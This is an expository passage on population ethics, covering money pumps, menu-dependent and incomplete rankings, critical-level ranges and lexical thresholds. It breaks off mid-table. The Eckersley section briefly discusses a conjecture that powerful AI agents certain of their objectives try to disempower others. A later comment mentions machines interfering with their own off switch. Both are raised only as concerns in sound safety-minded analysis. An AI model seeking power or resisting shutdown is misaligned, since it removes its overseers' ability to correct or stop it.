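The circular ranking of P, Q and R came from counting only the people who live in both of the outcomes compared. If a necessitarian instead considers all three outcomes together, the cycle disappears, because nobody lives in all three and so nobody counts. But then Ann's welfare decides between P and Q when those are the only options, and no longer counts when R is also an option.

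### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it certainly worse off than when it started. Agents with cyclic preferences are vulnerable to money pumps. An agent that prefers P to Q, R to P and Q to R, and starts with Q, will pay a little to switch to P, a little more to switch to R and a little more to get back to Q.

Narveson's slogan leads to a pump with only one person in it. Consider three worlds that are otherwise the same:

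- World 1: Alice never exists.
- World 2: Alice will exist and be slightly happy.
- World 3: Alice will exist and be very happy.

A trader offers the agent one cent to move from World 1 to World 2. The agent is neutral about creating Alice, so it takes the cent. The trader then asks for a dollar to move from World 2 to World 3. Alice will now exist and the agent favours making people happy, so it pays. Finally, the trader offers a cent to move from World 3 back to World 1. The agent is neutral about whether Alice exists, so it accepts and ends up back in World 1, 98 cents poorer.

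Giving new lives a little weight doesn't help. Suppose the agent gives the welfare of a person it might create a tenth of the usual weight, and a very happy life for Alice is worth 2 units before this discount. The agent will move to World 2 for nothing, then pay 1 unit to reach World 3. Because it values creating Alice at only 0.2, it will then accept half a unit to go back to World 1, which leaves it half a unit poorer than when it started.

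The agent in this story considers each trade separately. If it could foresee all three, it would predict that after paying the dollar it would sell Alice's existence for a cent. It would therefore refuse to pay and stop in World 2, one cent richer. This avoids the certain loss, but it leaves Alice only slightly happy, even though the agent would gladly have paid a dollar to make her very happy.

The money pump works against an intuition that many people have, but not against every theory based on it. A presentist won't pay for World 3, because Alice isn't alive yet. A necessitarian won't pay either, as long as World 1 is still available. An actualist may refuse the last trade, because if they refuse, Alice will actually exist and her happiness will count. An agent with a harm-based view who knows that World 3 will be offered will refuse the first trade, because Alice is worse off in World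 2 than she could have been. The trades also have to take place before Alice is born, since afterwards the last one would mean killing her.

### Counting only actual people

Actualism escapes this pump but has problems in other sequences of choices. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, traces the view to W. V. Quine, who held that future people's interests matter only if those people will actually exist. In Gustafsson's cases, an agent can either stop at once or continue to a second choice between two outcomes. The agent can predict what it will do at the second choice but cannot control it in advance.

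| Case | If the agent stops | If it continues: first outcome | If it continues: second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Alice 3 | Alice 2, Bob 5 | Alice 4, Bob 1 |
| Two | Alice 2 | Alice 1, Bob 7 | Alice 3 |

In Case One, Bob is certain to exist once the agent has continued. An agent that adds up the welfare of actual people would then choose the outcome with a total of 7 over the one with a total of 5, and Alice would get 2. If the agent instead stops, Alice is the only actual person. Stopping gives her 3 instead of 2, so by its own standard the agent was right to stop. But Alice would have had 4 if the agent had continued and chosen the outcome with a total of 5, so the opposite choices would have been better for the only person who counts.

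An actualist might answer that the opposite choices would have created Bob, who would then have counted too. This answer doesn't work in Case Two. If the agent continued, it would create Bob for a total of 8, leaving Alice with 1, so it stops and she gets 2. But it could have continued and not created Bob, which would have given Alice 3. Both outcomes contain only Alice, and the agent ends up with the one that is worse for her. An agent that maximises total welfare doesn't have this problem, because it counts Bob's 7 at both choices and creates him.

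Perhaps the agent should pick the best available plan and start on it, whatever it predicts it will do later. In Case Two it would then continue, aiming to give Alice 3. Gustafsson replies with a longer case, in which stopping at once gives Alice 1. If the agent continues, it can either create Bob at −8 and give Alice 2, or reach a third choice between Alice at −1 without Bob and both of them at −2.

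Suppose the agent would in fact stop. Only Alice is actual, and the best plan for her gives her 2, so the agent ought to continue. Suppose also that, if it continued, it would go on at the second choice and end up with both people at −2. Bob would then count at that choice as well. The three possible totals there are −6, −1 and −4, and the agent ought to go on and bring about the highest, −1, which leaves Alice at −1. An agent that followed the view at each choice would therefore give Alice −1, when stopping at once would have given her 1 and affected nobody else.

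Actualism is also odd when there is only one choice to make, because whether an option is right depends on whether the agent takes it. If the agent can choose any of the three outcomes in Case One and picks Alice at 3, only Alice is actual, and it should have picked the outcome that gives her 4. If it picks that outcome, Bob is actual too, and it should have picked the outcome with the total of 7.

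### Letting the ranking depend on the menu

The main reply to the pump is that the ranking of two worlds may depend on which other worlds are available. Decision theorists call the set of available options a menu. Let $C(S)$ be the set of options that are permissible when the menu is $S$. Many people who share Narveson's intuition would judge the three worlds as follows:

| Menu | Permissible |
|---|---|
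| Worlds 1 and 2 | both |
| Worlds 2 and 3 | World 3 |
| Worlds 1 and 3 | both |
| all three | Worlds 1 and 3 |

As with Broome's couple, World 2 is acceptable only when Alice could not be very happy instead.

To see how this blocks the pump, list where the agent can end up.

| Trades it accepts | Final world | Money |
|---|---|---|
| none | World 1 | 0 |
| the first | World 2 | +$0.01 |
| the first two | World 3 | −$0.99 |
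| all three | World 1 | −$0.98 |

World 2 is impermissible because the agent can get World 3 at a price it is willing to pay. Accepting all three trades is clearly worse than accepting none. The agent may therefore refuse every trade, or accept two and stop, and neither choice results in a pointless loss.

The reply works only if the agent knows which trades are coming and sticks to its plan. A trader who reveals the trades one at a time can still take its 98 cents. If the agent looks only at the last trade, it sees a choice between World 3 and World 1 with a cent attached, and has no reason to refuse the cent. To refuse it, the agent has to remember that it already turned down a World 1 in which it was 98 cents richer, so its choice depends on history.

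Menu dependence also fits poorly with the concern for Alice that motivated it. When World 3 is available, World 2 becomes impermissible for her sake, but the agent can comply by choosing World 1, where she never exists. Thornley describes this as a complaint that backfires.

The problem gets worse with two people. Suppose an agent can create nobody, or create twins with welfare of 99 and 100, and can choose which twin gets 100. Whichever twin gets 99 could have had 100, so on a harm-based view, creating the twins harms one of them either way, while creating nobody harms no one. If good lives give the agent no reason to create anyone, the agent must create neither twin. Thornley points out that nearly every couple in the early stages of a twin pregnancy faces a choice like this, since any division of their time and money leaves at least one child worse off than he could have been.

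A further difficulty arises when different people could exist.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Only Amy | 1 | – |
| Only Bobby | – | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Narrow person-affecting views permit either of the first two options when those are the only ones. Creating Amy at 1 wrongs nobody, because Amy is glad to be alive and Bobby never exists. Thornley asks what these views should permit when the agent can also create both people at 10.

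If creating only Amy remains permissible, the agent may leave her at 1 when it could have given her 10 and a companion with a good life. If creating both is permissible, the agent may lower Bobby from 100 to 10 just to add Amy at 10, which even the total view forbids. The remaining possibility is that the agent must create only Bobby, but then the option of creating both has made it wrong to create only Amy, even though the agent may not choose that option.

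Thornley compares this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. The waiter came back and said there was also cherry, so Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

Wide person-affecting views avoid the problem by requiring the agent to create Bobby rather than Amy from the start. But if the agent decides now whether to create Amy and years later whether to create Bobby, a wide view must either make the later decision depend on the earlier one or permit a pair of choices that it would forbid if the agent made both at once.

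Not everyone regards menu dependence as a defect. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham accepts it and claims that his theory solves the non-identity problem and the mere addition paradox while avoiding the repugnant conclusion.

### How much menu dependence is acceptable?

Morgenbesser's order seems irrational in a way that the judgments about Alice do not. Path Independence, the condition that $C(S \cup T) = C(C(S) \cup C(T))$, separates the two cases. Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, defends it as a minimal requirement, since the order in which an agent considers its options has no ethical significance. It is equivalent to two simpler conditions taken together:

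- Property α: an option that is permissible in a large menu is permissible in any smaller menu that contains it. If $S \subseteq T$, then $C(T) \cap S \subseteq C(S)$.
- Aizerman's Axiom: removing impermissible options doesn't make any other option permissible. If $C(T) \subseteq S \subseteq T$, then $C(S) \subseteq C(T)$.

The judgments about Alice satisfy both. World 3 makes World 2 impermissible, but World 3 is itself permissible. These judgments also follow from two fixed rankings, one ordering the worlds 3, 2, 1 and the other 1, 3, 2. An option is permissible if it comes top in at least one of them. Stewart notes that every path-independent pattern of choice can be represented this way, so the agent behaves as if it had several complete rankings and had not decided between them.

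Morgenbesser violates Aizerman's Axiom, because taking cherry off the menu makes apple acceptable again. A narrow view also violates it if the option of creating both people rules out creating only Amy.

### The paradox under Path Independence

Stewart proves that menu dependence within these limits does not also dissolve the mere addition paradox, though a person-affecting theorist might hope it would. The proof uses a world M, which adds people to A without changing anything for the original ten.

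| World | Who lives, and how well | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 |
| M | the same 10 at 100, and 990 more at 1 | 1,990 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 |

The paradox now consists of three judgments about pairs. M is permissible when the alternative is A, because it only adds lives worth living. Only Z is permissible when the alternative is M, because Z has the same number of people, higher total welfare and perfect equality. Only A is permissible when the alternative is Z, because otherwise the agent accepts a form of the repugnant conclusion.

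Now let all three worlds be available. If the agent compares M with Z first, Path Independence gives

$$C(\{A, M, Z\}) = C(\{A\} \cup C(\{M, Z\})) = C(\{A, Z\}) = \{A\}$$

If it compares A with Z first, then

$$C(\{A, M, Z\}) = C(C(\{A, Z\}) \cup \{M\}) = C(\{A, M\})$$

which contains M. So M both is and is not permissible. The proof doesn't assume that "better than" is transitive, or even that the agent's choices come from any ranking of pairs.

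Stewart's version of the repugnant conclusion is that Z is permissible when the alternative is A, which is weaker than the usual claim that Z is better. An agent could escape the contradiction by treating both A and Z as permissible. It would then treat A, M and Z exactly as it treated Worlds 1, 2 and 3. But moving from World 1 to World 3 makes nobody worse off, while moving from A to Z leaves each of the original ten people 97 points worse off. People who hold a person-affecting view have more reason than most to resist the move to Z.

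The philosopher Johann Frick proposes a different solution, which Stewart examines at length. Frick accepts all three judgments about pairs and holds that only A is permissible when all three worlds are available. When Z is available, the inequality in M becomes an injustice, which rules M out even though Z is not permissible either. When the only alternative is A, the 990 lives worth living can exist only with the inequality, so M is acceptable. This is a more serious argument for the pattern than the pie example, because it explains what difference the availability of Z makes. The pattern still violates Aizerman's Axiom, and therefore Path Independence.

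One of Stewart's two worries about it is that if the ranking may change freely from menu to menu, it rules out no choices. Whatever an agent does, we can say that it ranks the options it chose from each menu above those it rejected. The same is true if we treat "M when Z is available" and "M when Z isn't available" as different options, because then no two menus share an option and the agent's choices can't be inconsistent.

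The other worry concerns an agent that knows it will get all three options in sequence. Frick holds that it should judge them as if it had them all at once, so it must refuse M even while A is the only alternative. Its choices then satisfy Path Independence, but it gives up the judgment that mere additions are permissible.

### Weaker conditions and a rule that meets them

Weakening Path Independence a little doesn't remove the contradiction. Two conditions on small menus are enough to produce it:

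- If an option is permissible among three and is also permissible in a pair with one of the other two, it is permissible in a pair with the remaining one.
- If two options are both permissible in some menu, neither of them is the only permissible option in a larger menu.

By the first condition, neither Z nor M can be permissible among all three worlds, because Z is not permissible against A and M is not permissible against Z. That leaves only A, so the first condition makes A permissible against M. Since M is also permissible against A, the second condition implies that A cannot be the only permissible option among the three, which is a contradiction. Someone who finds Path Independence too demanding for menus of a million populations therefore still faces the paradox with a menu of three.

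Frick has to reject the second condition, but he can still limit how the ranking changes between menus. He can require that if X is at least as good as Y in some menu, it is also at least as good in every smaller menu that contains both. Adding options may then break a tie but never reverse a strict preference. A family of complete and transitive rankings, one for each menu, can meet this requirement and produce an agent's choices exactly when those choices satisfy Property α. Many patterns of choice violate Property α, so this answers Stewart's first worry. The requirement also fits Frick's judgments. In pairwise comparisons, A is better than Z and Z is better than M, so the order among all three must be A, Z, M, which breaks the tie between A and M in favour of A.

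One simple rule produces these judgments for menus of any size. It ranks a population X above a population Y in either of two cases:

- X and Y are the same size, and X has the higher total.
- X is smaller and has the higher average, and Y is not just X with people added.

An option is permissible if nothing else on the menu ranks above it. The rule never ranks a larger population above a smaller one, so any cycle in the ranking would have to consist of populations of equal size. The rule ranks these by their totals, and a ranking by totals can't contain a cycle. Every menu therefore has at least one permissible option. The rule permits both options when the menu is A and M, only Z when it is M and Z, and only A when it is A and Z.

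Strangely, however, an agent that follows the rule may add 990 people at 1 if the original ten gain nothing, but not if each of them gains a point. In A+, the original ten have 101 instead of 100, so A+ is not just A with people added. The exception therefore doesn't apply, and A ranks above A+ because its average is higher. A defender could widen the exception to cover additions that also benefit the existing people. But the rule still could not rank A+ *above* A, because it ranks A above Z and Z above A+, and this would complete a cycle.

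The rule also implies the sadistic conclusion. If one person lives at 97, adding three people at 1 gives an average of 25, while adding one person at −1 gives an average of 48, so the rule ranks adding the bad life higher. A variant that compares the worst-off people instead of the averages avoids this.

Both versions are vulnerable to money pumps. An agent that accepts a cent to switch worlds whenever it ranks neither above the other will accept a cent to move from A to M, pay to move from M to Z, and pay again to return to A.

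### Right action without "better than"

One could also stop ranking outcomes and ask only which actions are right. David Boonin argued that the mere addition paradox can be solved this way, because permissibility need not be transitive. Gregory Kavka had proposed a principle that would require a form of transitivity: if X is permissible in a choice between X and Y, and Y is permissible in a choice between Y and Z, then X is permissible when all three are available. The Alice case is a counterexample, because World 2 is permissible in a choice between Worlds 1 and 2, and World 1 is permissible in a choice between Worlds 1 and 3, but World 2 is wrong when all three are available.

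Arrhenius agrees with Boonin that Kavka's principle fails, but in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* he shows that the paradox arises even without it. He states four conditions that apply within a single menu of options, whatever else is on it. Under the first, it is wrong to choose an equal population if another equal population of the same size is available in which everyone is better off. Under each of the other three, if one option is wrong in a situation, another is also wrong in that situation.

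Let the agent choose between A, A+, Z and a world with 1,000 people at 4.

1. Choosing Z is wrong, because everyone could have had 4 instead of 3.
2. If Z is wrong, so is A+, which has the same number of people, a lower average and great inequality.
3. If A+ is wrong, so is A, because in A+ the original ten people are better off and the others have lives worth living.
4. If A is wrong, so is the world with 1,000 people at 4, by a version of Quality.

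Every available action is wrong. Arrhenius finds this unacceptable because he thinks it should at least be logically possible for an agent to avoid doing wrong. Someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas could accept it and add that we should try not to get into such situations.

A similar argument works for rankings of value. If Z is better than A+, A+ is better than A, and A is better than Z, then whichever world the agent picks, it could have picked a better one. Giving up transitivity makes these three judgments consistent but leaves the agent without a best option. If no action is right or wrong when the ranking is circular, then adding a fourth world in which everyone's life is terrible means that choosing it isn't wrong either, because there is still no option at least as good as every alternative.

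Frick's view points to a weakness in the third step. If A+ is wrong because its inequality was avoidable, that reason doesn't apply to A, which has no inequality. Arrhenius grants that the condition used in this step may not be sensitive enough to the menu, and that it was already the most doubtful one. He reports that a more complicated proof can replace it with versions of Weak Non-Sadism and Non-Extreme Priority that apply to actions. To escape that proof through menu dependence, one would have to describe an option whose availability makes it acceptable to create a great many horrible lives instead of happy ones, or to give one person a tiny benefit instead of giving a vast number of people a very large one. Arrhenius finds it hard to imagine such an option.

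## Views that leave some populations unranked

Menu-dependent views keep the judgments in the mere addition paradox by letting comparisons change with the available options. An agent can instead keep its comparisons the same whatever the options are, but leave some populations unranked, which makes its ranking incomplete. Parfit suggested that A+ is not worse than A, but not at least as good as A either.

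### Gaps, ties and ignorance

An agent that is indifferent between two options may pick either, and so may an agent that can't rank them. We can tell the two agents apart by slightly improving one option. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether agents must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose a woman prefers neither, and someone adds a dollar to the egg. If she was indifferent before, she now prefers the egg with the dollar, so if she still has no preference, she hadn't ranked the two original options.

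Being unable to rank two options also differs from not knowing which is better. An agent can know everything about the egg and the album and still be unable to rank them. By contrast, someone choosing between two sealed envelopes may have no idea which holds more money, but opening them would settle it. Until then, if she expects the same amount from both, a dollar taped to one is enough reason to take it.

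Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, distinguishes two ways that things can go unranked. One person's height and another's intelligence are incomparable because they have no scale in common. Einstein and Bach may instead be on a par as geniuses. Neither was the greater genius, and finishing *The Art of the Fugue* wouldn't have made Bach greater than Einstein, yet each was a greater genius than some people in the other's field. Parfit meant that A and A+ are on a par.

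### A range of critical levels

Blackorby and colleagues turned Parfit's suggestion into a formula. Instead of one critical level, the agent has a set $C$ of them, and it ranks a population $X$ at least as high as $Y$ only if $X$ scores at least as well at every level in the set:

$$\sum_{i \in X} (w_i - c) \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in Y} (w_i - c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Let $C$ run from 0 to 5. The gap between two scores changes at a constant rate as $c$ rises, so we only need to check $c = 0$ and $c = 5$.

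| World | Who lives, and how well | Score at level 0 | Score at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 950 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 101, and 990 more at 1 | 2,000 | −3,000 |
| Z | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | −2,000 |

Z scores 1,000 more than A+ at every level, so Z is better than A+. A scores lower than both at level 0 and higher than both at level 5, so it is unranked against each of them. Improving A+ to Z doesn't settle the comparison with A, as one would expect when there is a gap in the ranking.

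The proof that a population can't have two critical levels doesn't rule out the range. If adding Cara at 3 and adding her at 4 are each unranked against adding nobody, rather than exactly as good, Cara at 4 can still be better than Cara at 3.

On this view, no number of people at 3 is better than A, so the view avoids the repugnant conclusion as long as every life barely worth living falls within the range. Lives at 6 are above the range, and 951 of them are better than A. But Z isn't worse than A either, and many people want to say that it is. A weaker form of the sadistic conclusion also remains. Adding one person at −100 is better than adding a hundred people at 1 when the level is 5, but not when it is 0, so the agent can't say that creating the tormented person is worse. Starting the range at 3 would make A better than Z, but it would also make creating the tormented person better than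 creating the hundred.

### How neutral lives cancel gains and losses

A range is appealing partly because it seems to fit the common belief that adding people is usually neither good nor bad. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and objects that the range does not capture it. If new lives were neutral in the ordinary sense, an agent could ignore them and judge a change by its effects on everybody else. But under the range view, new lives can cancel a real gain or loss.

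In the move from A to A+, each of the original ten gains a point, and the newcomers at 1 are all within the range. This should be an improvement, but the agent can't rank it. In the move from A to Z, each of the ten falls from 100 to 3, and the newcomers at 3 are also within the range. This should make things worse, but the agent can't rank it either. Each newcomer at 3 can cancel a loss of up to three points or a gain of up to two. Most large policies change how many people are born, so an agent with this view could seldom say that a policy that impoverishes the living is bad overall.

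Critics call this greediness. Rabinowicz (2009) argues in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality* that it is acceptable. A defender can say that an unranked addition was never supposed to be like adding nothing. This reply is coherent, but it gives up the idea that made the range attractive, that decision-makers could ignore changes in population.

Broome's own view is that there is a single neutral level, but its location is vague. Nebel points out that this has the same form as the range view, so A+ is either better than A, worse than A or equally good, but nobody can say which. Broome's view also has the same trouble with cancelling, and in *Cost‐benefit analysis and population* (2000) he calls its implications for cost-benefit analysis incredible.

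Broome also argues that gaps and vagueness can't coexist. The top of the range is surely vague. If a life is near the top, we can deny that adding it makes things worse, but we can't deny that adding it makes things better. Broome's "collapsing principle" then implies that adding the life makes things better, so the vagueness disappears. Nebel rejects the principle. If a table is flat and it is vague whether the pavement is, we can deny that the pavement is flatter than the table, since nothing is flatter than something flat. We can't deny that the table is flatter than the pavement, but we still can't assert that it is.

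### Why size alone does not explain a gap

Nebel also agrees with Broome that the range is arbitrary. Convincing cases of parity involve a conflict between values. Sartre described a student who had to choose between going to war, which was the more patriotic option, and staying with his mother, which was the more loving one. Patriotism and love can't be weighed exactly against each other. Nebel generalizes from such cases that two options are on a par only if each is better than the other in some way.

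Adding a person with a good life doesn't seem to make a population worse in any respect. One could count each critical level as a separate respect in which populations are good or bad, but Nebel compares this to counting "better according to some pundit" as a way of being a better president. A+ does contain more welfare and less equality than A, but that conflict can't explain why the range view leaves populations unranked. With a range from 0 to 5, the view doesn't rank one person at 2 against three people at 3, although everyone within each population is equally well off.

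The gap does not seem to arise because the populations are good for different people. If it did, a world containing only Ann at welfare level 4 would be on a par with one containing only Bob at 4, rather than equally good. But if Bob were at 5, his world would clearly be better than Ann's. Since such a small improvement is enough to make his world better, the original two worlds were equally good.

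Another possible view is that any difference in population size creates a margin of imprecision, which a new life must overcome before it counts. Nebel replies that the margin shouldn't depend on whether the life is good or bad. If it keeps slightly good lives from counting, it should do the same for slightly bad ones. Two people at −1 would then be no worse than one person at −1, but they are worse. Saying that only good lives create a margin would be another arbitrary stipulation.

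### Goods of different kinds

Nebel thinks that incommensurability can still solve the problem if it lies inside welfare itself. Suppose lives can be good in important ways, such as love, knowledge and achievement, and in trivial ways, such as mild pleasure. Let $I$ be the sum of the important goods in a population and $T$ the sum of the trivial ones. Then $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ if either

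1. $I_X - I_Y > \Delta$, or
2. $I_X \ge I_Y$, and either $T_X \ge T_Y$ or $\dfrac{I_X - I_Y}{T_Y - T_X} > \dfrac{\Delta}{\delta}$.

An advantage of more than $\Delta$ in important goods outweighs any amount of trivial goods. A smaller advantage outweighs trivial goods only up to a limit set by the second threshold, $\delta$, and beyond that limit the populations are unranked.

For example, let each excellent life contain 10 units of important good, let each life in Z contain 3 units of trivial good, and set $\Delta$ at 50 and $\delta$ at 1,000. Ten excellent lives have an advantage of 100, so they are better than any number of lives like those in Z. Five excellent lives have an advantage of only 50, so they are better than 333 of the lives in Z but unranked against 334 or more.

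The gaps are necessary because a complete ranking can't combine separability with a threshold of this kind, a proof Nebel credits to Jensen. If the ranking were complete, five excellent lives would be at most as good as 334 lives from Z. By separability, ten excellent lives would be at most as good as five excellent lives plus 334 from Z, which would be at most as good as 668 from Z. But ten excellent lives are better than any number of lives from Z. To keep the ranking complete and separable, the agent would have to hold that even one excellent life outweighs every population of mediocre ones, which Nebel finds absurd. With gaps, the populations before and after each step are unranked, and two such steps can lead to a definitely worse population.

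Such an agent ranks A+ above A, because A+ has extra trivial goods, and ranks both above Z, which lacks the important ones. It rejects Inequality Aversion, since no number of small pleasures makes up for the loss of ten excellent lives. The view depends on a theory of what makes life worth living, and someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, and that all pleasures trade off against each other, can't use it. The repugnant conclusion also returns if important goods come in tiny amounts that add up, because a vast population of barely virtuous people would then rank above a smaller population of noble ones. Nebel could answer that some important goods, like being free, are all or nothing. He later published a version of the theory as the lexical-threshold view, in *Totalism without Repugnance* (2022).

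### Eckersley's case against complete objectives

Nebel wants gaps in the ranking because he thinks the values themselves have gaps, while Eckersley wants them because he thinks nobody knows how to close them safely. He has in mind systems that help to allocate doctors' time, assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, or choose targets in war. Existing public metrics have the same difficulty, including the value of a statistical life that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses and the quality-adjusted life years that Britain's National Health Service uses. A system with a complete objective must violate at least one condition of each impossibility theorem, and Eckersley thinks it irresponsible to choose which condition to violate while there is so little agreement.

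He argues that learning the objective from people doesn't help. If the trained network outputs a complete ranking, the theorems apply to it, and the human supervisors' pairwise judgments contain the same conflicts. He proposes that the system should be able to register when people are torn. Present methods tend to record this as a tie or as missing information.

His argument is stronger against false confidence than in favour of gaps, because an incomplete ranking also favours some ethical views over others. Using the range from 0 to 5 leaves open whether A+ is at least as good as A and whether A is at least as good as Z, but it means fully accepting Egalitarian Dominance. A designer has to decide which comparisons to leave open, and people who disagree about ethics disagree about that decision too.

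Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and an agent torn between A and Z could still want power, because power would help it bring about either.

### One open comparison is not enough

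An agent cannot escape a circular impossibility proof by leaving a single comparison unranked and keeping the rest. Eckersley's first theorem rules this out in general, and it failed for the four-condition proof when only Dominance Addition was weakened.

Call the worlds in the circle $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, and suppose the agent leaves open only the comparison between $w_n$ and $w_1$. All the others hold, so each world is at least as good as the one before it:

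$$w_1 \precsim w_2 \precsim \cdots \precsim w_n$$

By transitivity, $w_n$ is at least as good as $w_1$. This contradicts the assumption that the agent leaves that pair unranked. The same reasoning applies whichever single comparison in the circle is left unranked, so the agent has to leave at least two unranked.

Two unranked comparisons are enough, because they split the cycle into separate chains. The range view does this to Arrhenius's four-condition proof by leaving unranked the comparisons that Dominance Addition and Quality settle. Eckersley states the theorem in terms of conditions, but its proof concerns comparisons. The two counts agree when each condition supplies one comparison, as in his examples.

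### Probabilities over rankings

The alternative is to suppose that some complete ranking is correct and to spread probability over the candidates. Eckersley's second theorem says that in a circle of $n$ conditions, the agent can't make the probability of violation less than $1/n$ for all of them. He derives this from the limits that transitivity places on the probabilities, but there is a shorter route. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition. So if $v_i$ is the probability that the correct ranking violates condition $i$, then

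$$v_1 + v_2 + \cdots + v_n \ge 1$$

and the largest $v_i$ is at least $1/n$. With four conditions, at least one has a 25% chance or more of being false. The rankings by total welfare, by average welfare and by the best-off person, and the one that counts all populations as equally good, each violate a different one of the four, so probability 1/4 on each ranking reaches this bound exactly. An agent that is certain of Egalitarian Dominance must drop the last of these rankings, and then at least one of the other three conditions has a probability of violation of 1/3 or more.

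An agent that assigns probabilities to rankings still needs a rule for choosing between worlds. Suppose it gives probability 1/3 to each of the other three rankings, which are, from best to worst, Z, A+, A (by total welfare); A, Z, A+ (by average welfare); and A+, A, Z (by the best-off person's welfare). Then Z is better than A+, A+ is better than A, and A is better than Z, each with probability 2/3. If the agent always takes the option more likely to be better, it will go round in a circle and be open to a money pump. It could average the theories' scores, but that produces one complete ranking again. Eckersley adds that with any fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare, one can swamp the other once the population changes enough. One of his suggestions is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision.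 A, A+ and Z each have a 1/3 probability of being best, so this agent would ask.

### Acting without a verdict

Eckersley lists possible responses for an agent that cannot rank some of its options, including doing nothing, asking people, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option and treating the unranked options as equally good. He admits that none is ideal.

Doing nothing also leads to some history. If a health service postpones a decision about fertility treatment, some children will never be born. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, therefore treat deferring and seeking outside input as morally significant steps that a machine's designers must get right. Asking people moves the decision to someone with authority to make it, but they may be just as undecided.

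Treating unranked options as equally good leads to contradictions. If A were as good as A+ and as good as Z, then A+ would be as good as Z, but A+ is worse than Z. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the general point that when an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third, no utility function can represent its preferences.

Choosing at random between A and Z is harmless when the agent faces the choice only once and the outcome of each option is certain. Gambles, such as those where a fair coin decides the outcome, are harder to handle.

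| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | Z |
| Second | A+ | A |

Both gambles give an even chance of A. Otherwise, the first gives Z and the second gives A+, which is worse than Z, so the first gamble looks better. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the agent can't rank the two results. Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses the two principles that conflict here. One requires an agent to prefer better chances, and the other permits it not to disprefer a gamble that is sure not to give it a dispreferred outcome. An agent with the range view can follow the first principle by comparing expected scores at every critical level, since the first gamble has the higher expected score at all of them.

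Random choice also goes wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the agent is about to bring about Z and can switch to A. The two are unranked, so it switches. It can then switch from A to A+, which are also unranked, so it switches again. It ends up with A+, which it ranks below Z, when it could have kept Z. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a remedy: an agent that has turned down an option never chooses anything it ranks below that option. The agent has turned down Z, so it must refuse A+.

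Suppose a second agent started with A and was never offered Z. Both agents can now keep A or switch to A+. Each option would lead to the same people having the same welfare whichever agent chose it, but the first agent must refuse the switch and the second may accept it. Their permitted choices depend on an offer that is no longer open, so an agent that follows the rule needs a record of what it has turned down.

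### The money pump against gaps and the reply

The switches from Z to A to A+ are already a simple money pump, but the agent's ranking doesn't force it to make them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs a pump in which he thinks the ranking does force the agent to accept the trades. In it, the agent starts with A, knows in advance which offers are coming, and cares slightly about money.

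| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, minus $1 | offer 2 |
| 2 | A, minus $2 | offer 3 |
| 3 | Z | offer 4 |
| 4 | Z, minus $1 | A |

The argument works backwards from offer 4, where the options are unranked, so the agent might take either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with Z minus a dollar, which is worse than Z, and couldn't lead to anything better than Z, so a cautious agent accepts Z. Offer 2 is then in effect a choice between A minus two dollars and Z, which are unranked, so again the agent might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with A minus two dollars and couldn't lead to anything better than A minus one dollar. So the agent accepts offer 1, and pays a dollar for a world it could have had for free by refusing all four offers.

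An agent escapes if it never accepts an option worse than one it has turned down. If it refuses Z at offer 3, it won't accept Z minus a dollar at offer 4, so refusing at offer 3 carries no risk. If it refuses A minus a dollar at offer 1, it won't accept A minus two dollars at offer 2. It can therefore safely refuse every offer and keep A.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. If the rule excluded an option for being worse than one the agent had turned down, and the only option left was worse still, then by transitivity both would be worse than the one turned down. An agent with foresight would not have turned that one down.

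Gustafsson objects that a rejected option is a sunk cost. At offer 4, the agent can no longer get Z without the fee, and he holds that only its preferences between the options still open should guide its choice. This is plausible when those preferences settle the choice, but when they don't, the agent loses nothing by basing its choice on what it turned down earlier, and it avoids a sure loss. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect that capable agents will have complete rankings, though it shows what an agent with an incomplete ranking has to give up. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also denies that rationality requires completeness.

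*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes that an agent avoid such losses by picking among the plans it finds acceptable at the time of choosing. A commenter objects that once the agent has settled on a plan, it will behave as though its ranking were complete. The author replies that one choice doesn't reveal a ranking, since an agent offered A, A+ and Z could choose A today and Z tomorrow if it faced the same three options afresh. The commenter answers that the agent's behavior after it has chosen is what matters for some purposes, such as building a machine that doesn't interfere with its own off switch.

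## Whether the welfare of people already dead should affect the ranking

An agent that ranks histories by average welfare needs to know how well everyone who has already died lived, which is hard to find out. Parfit gave the usual version of the objection to this view, which is that whether it is good to have a child today shouldn't depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the objection back to Jeff McMahan in 1981.

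### Egyptians and Euclid

Suppose ten people have lived and died, and an agent can add ten more at welfare level 60. The table shows how adding them changes the score of the whole history on the average view and on rank-discounting with a factor of 0.9.

| How the ten dead people lived | Average, before and after | Rank-discounted score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| at 100 | 100, then 80 | 651, then 618 |
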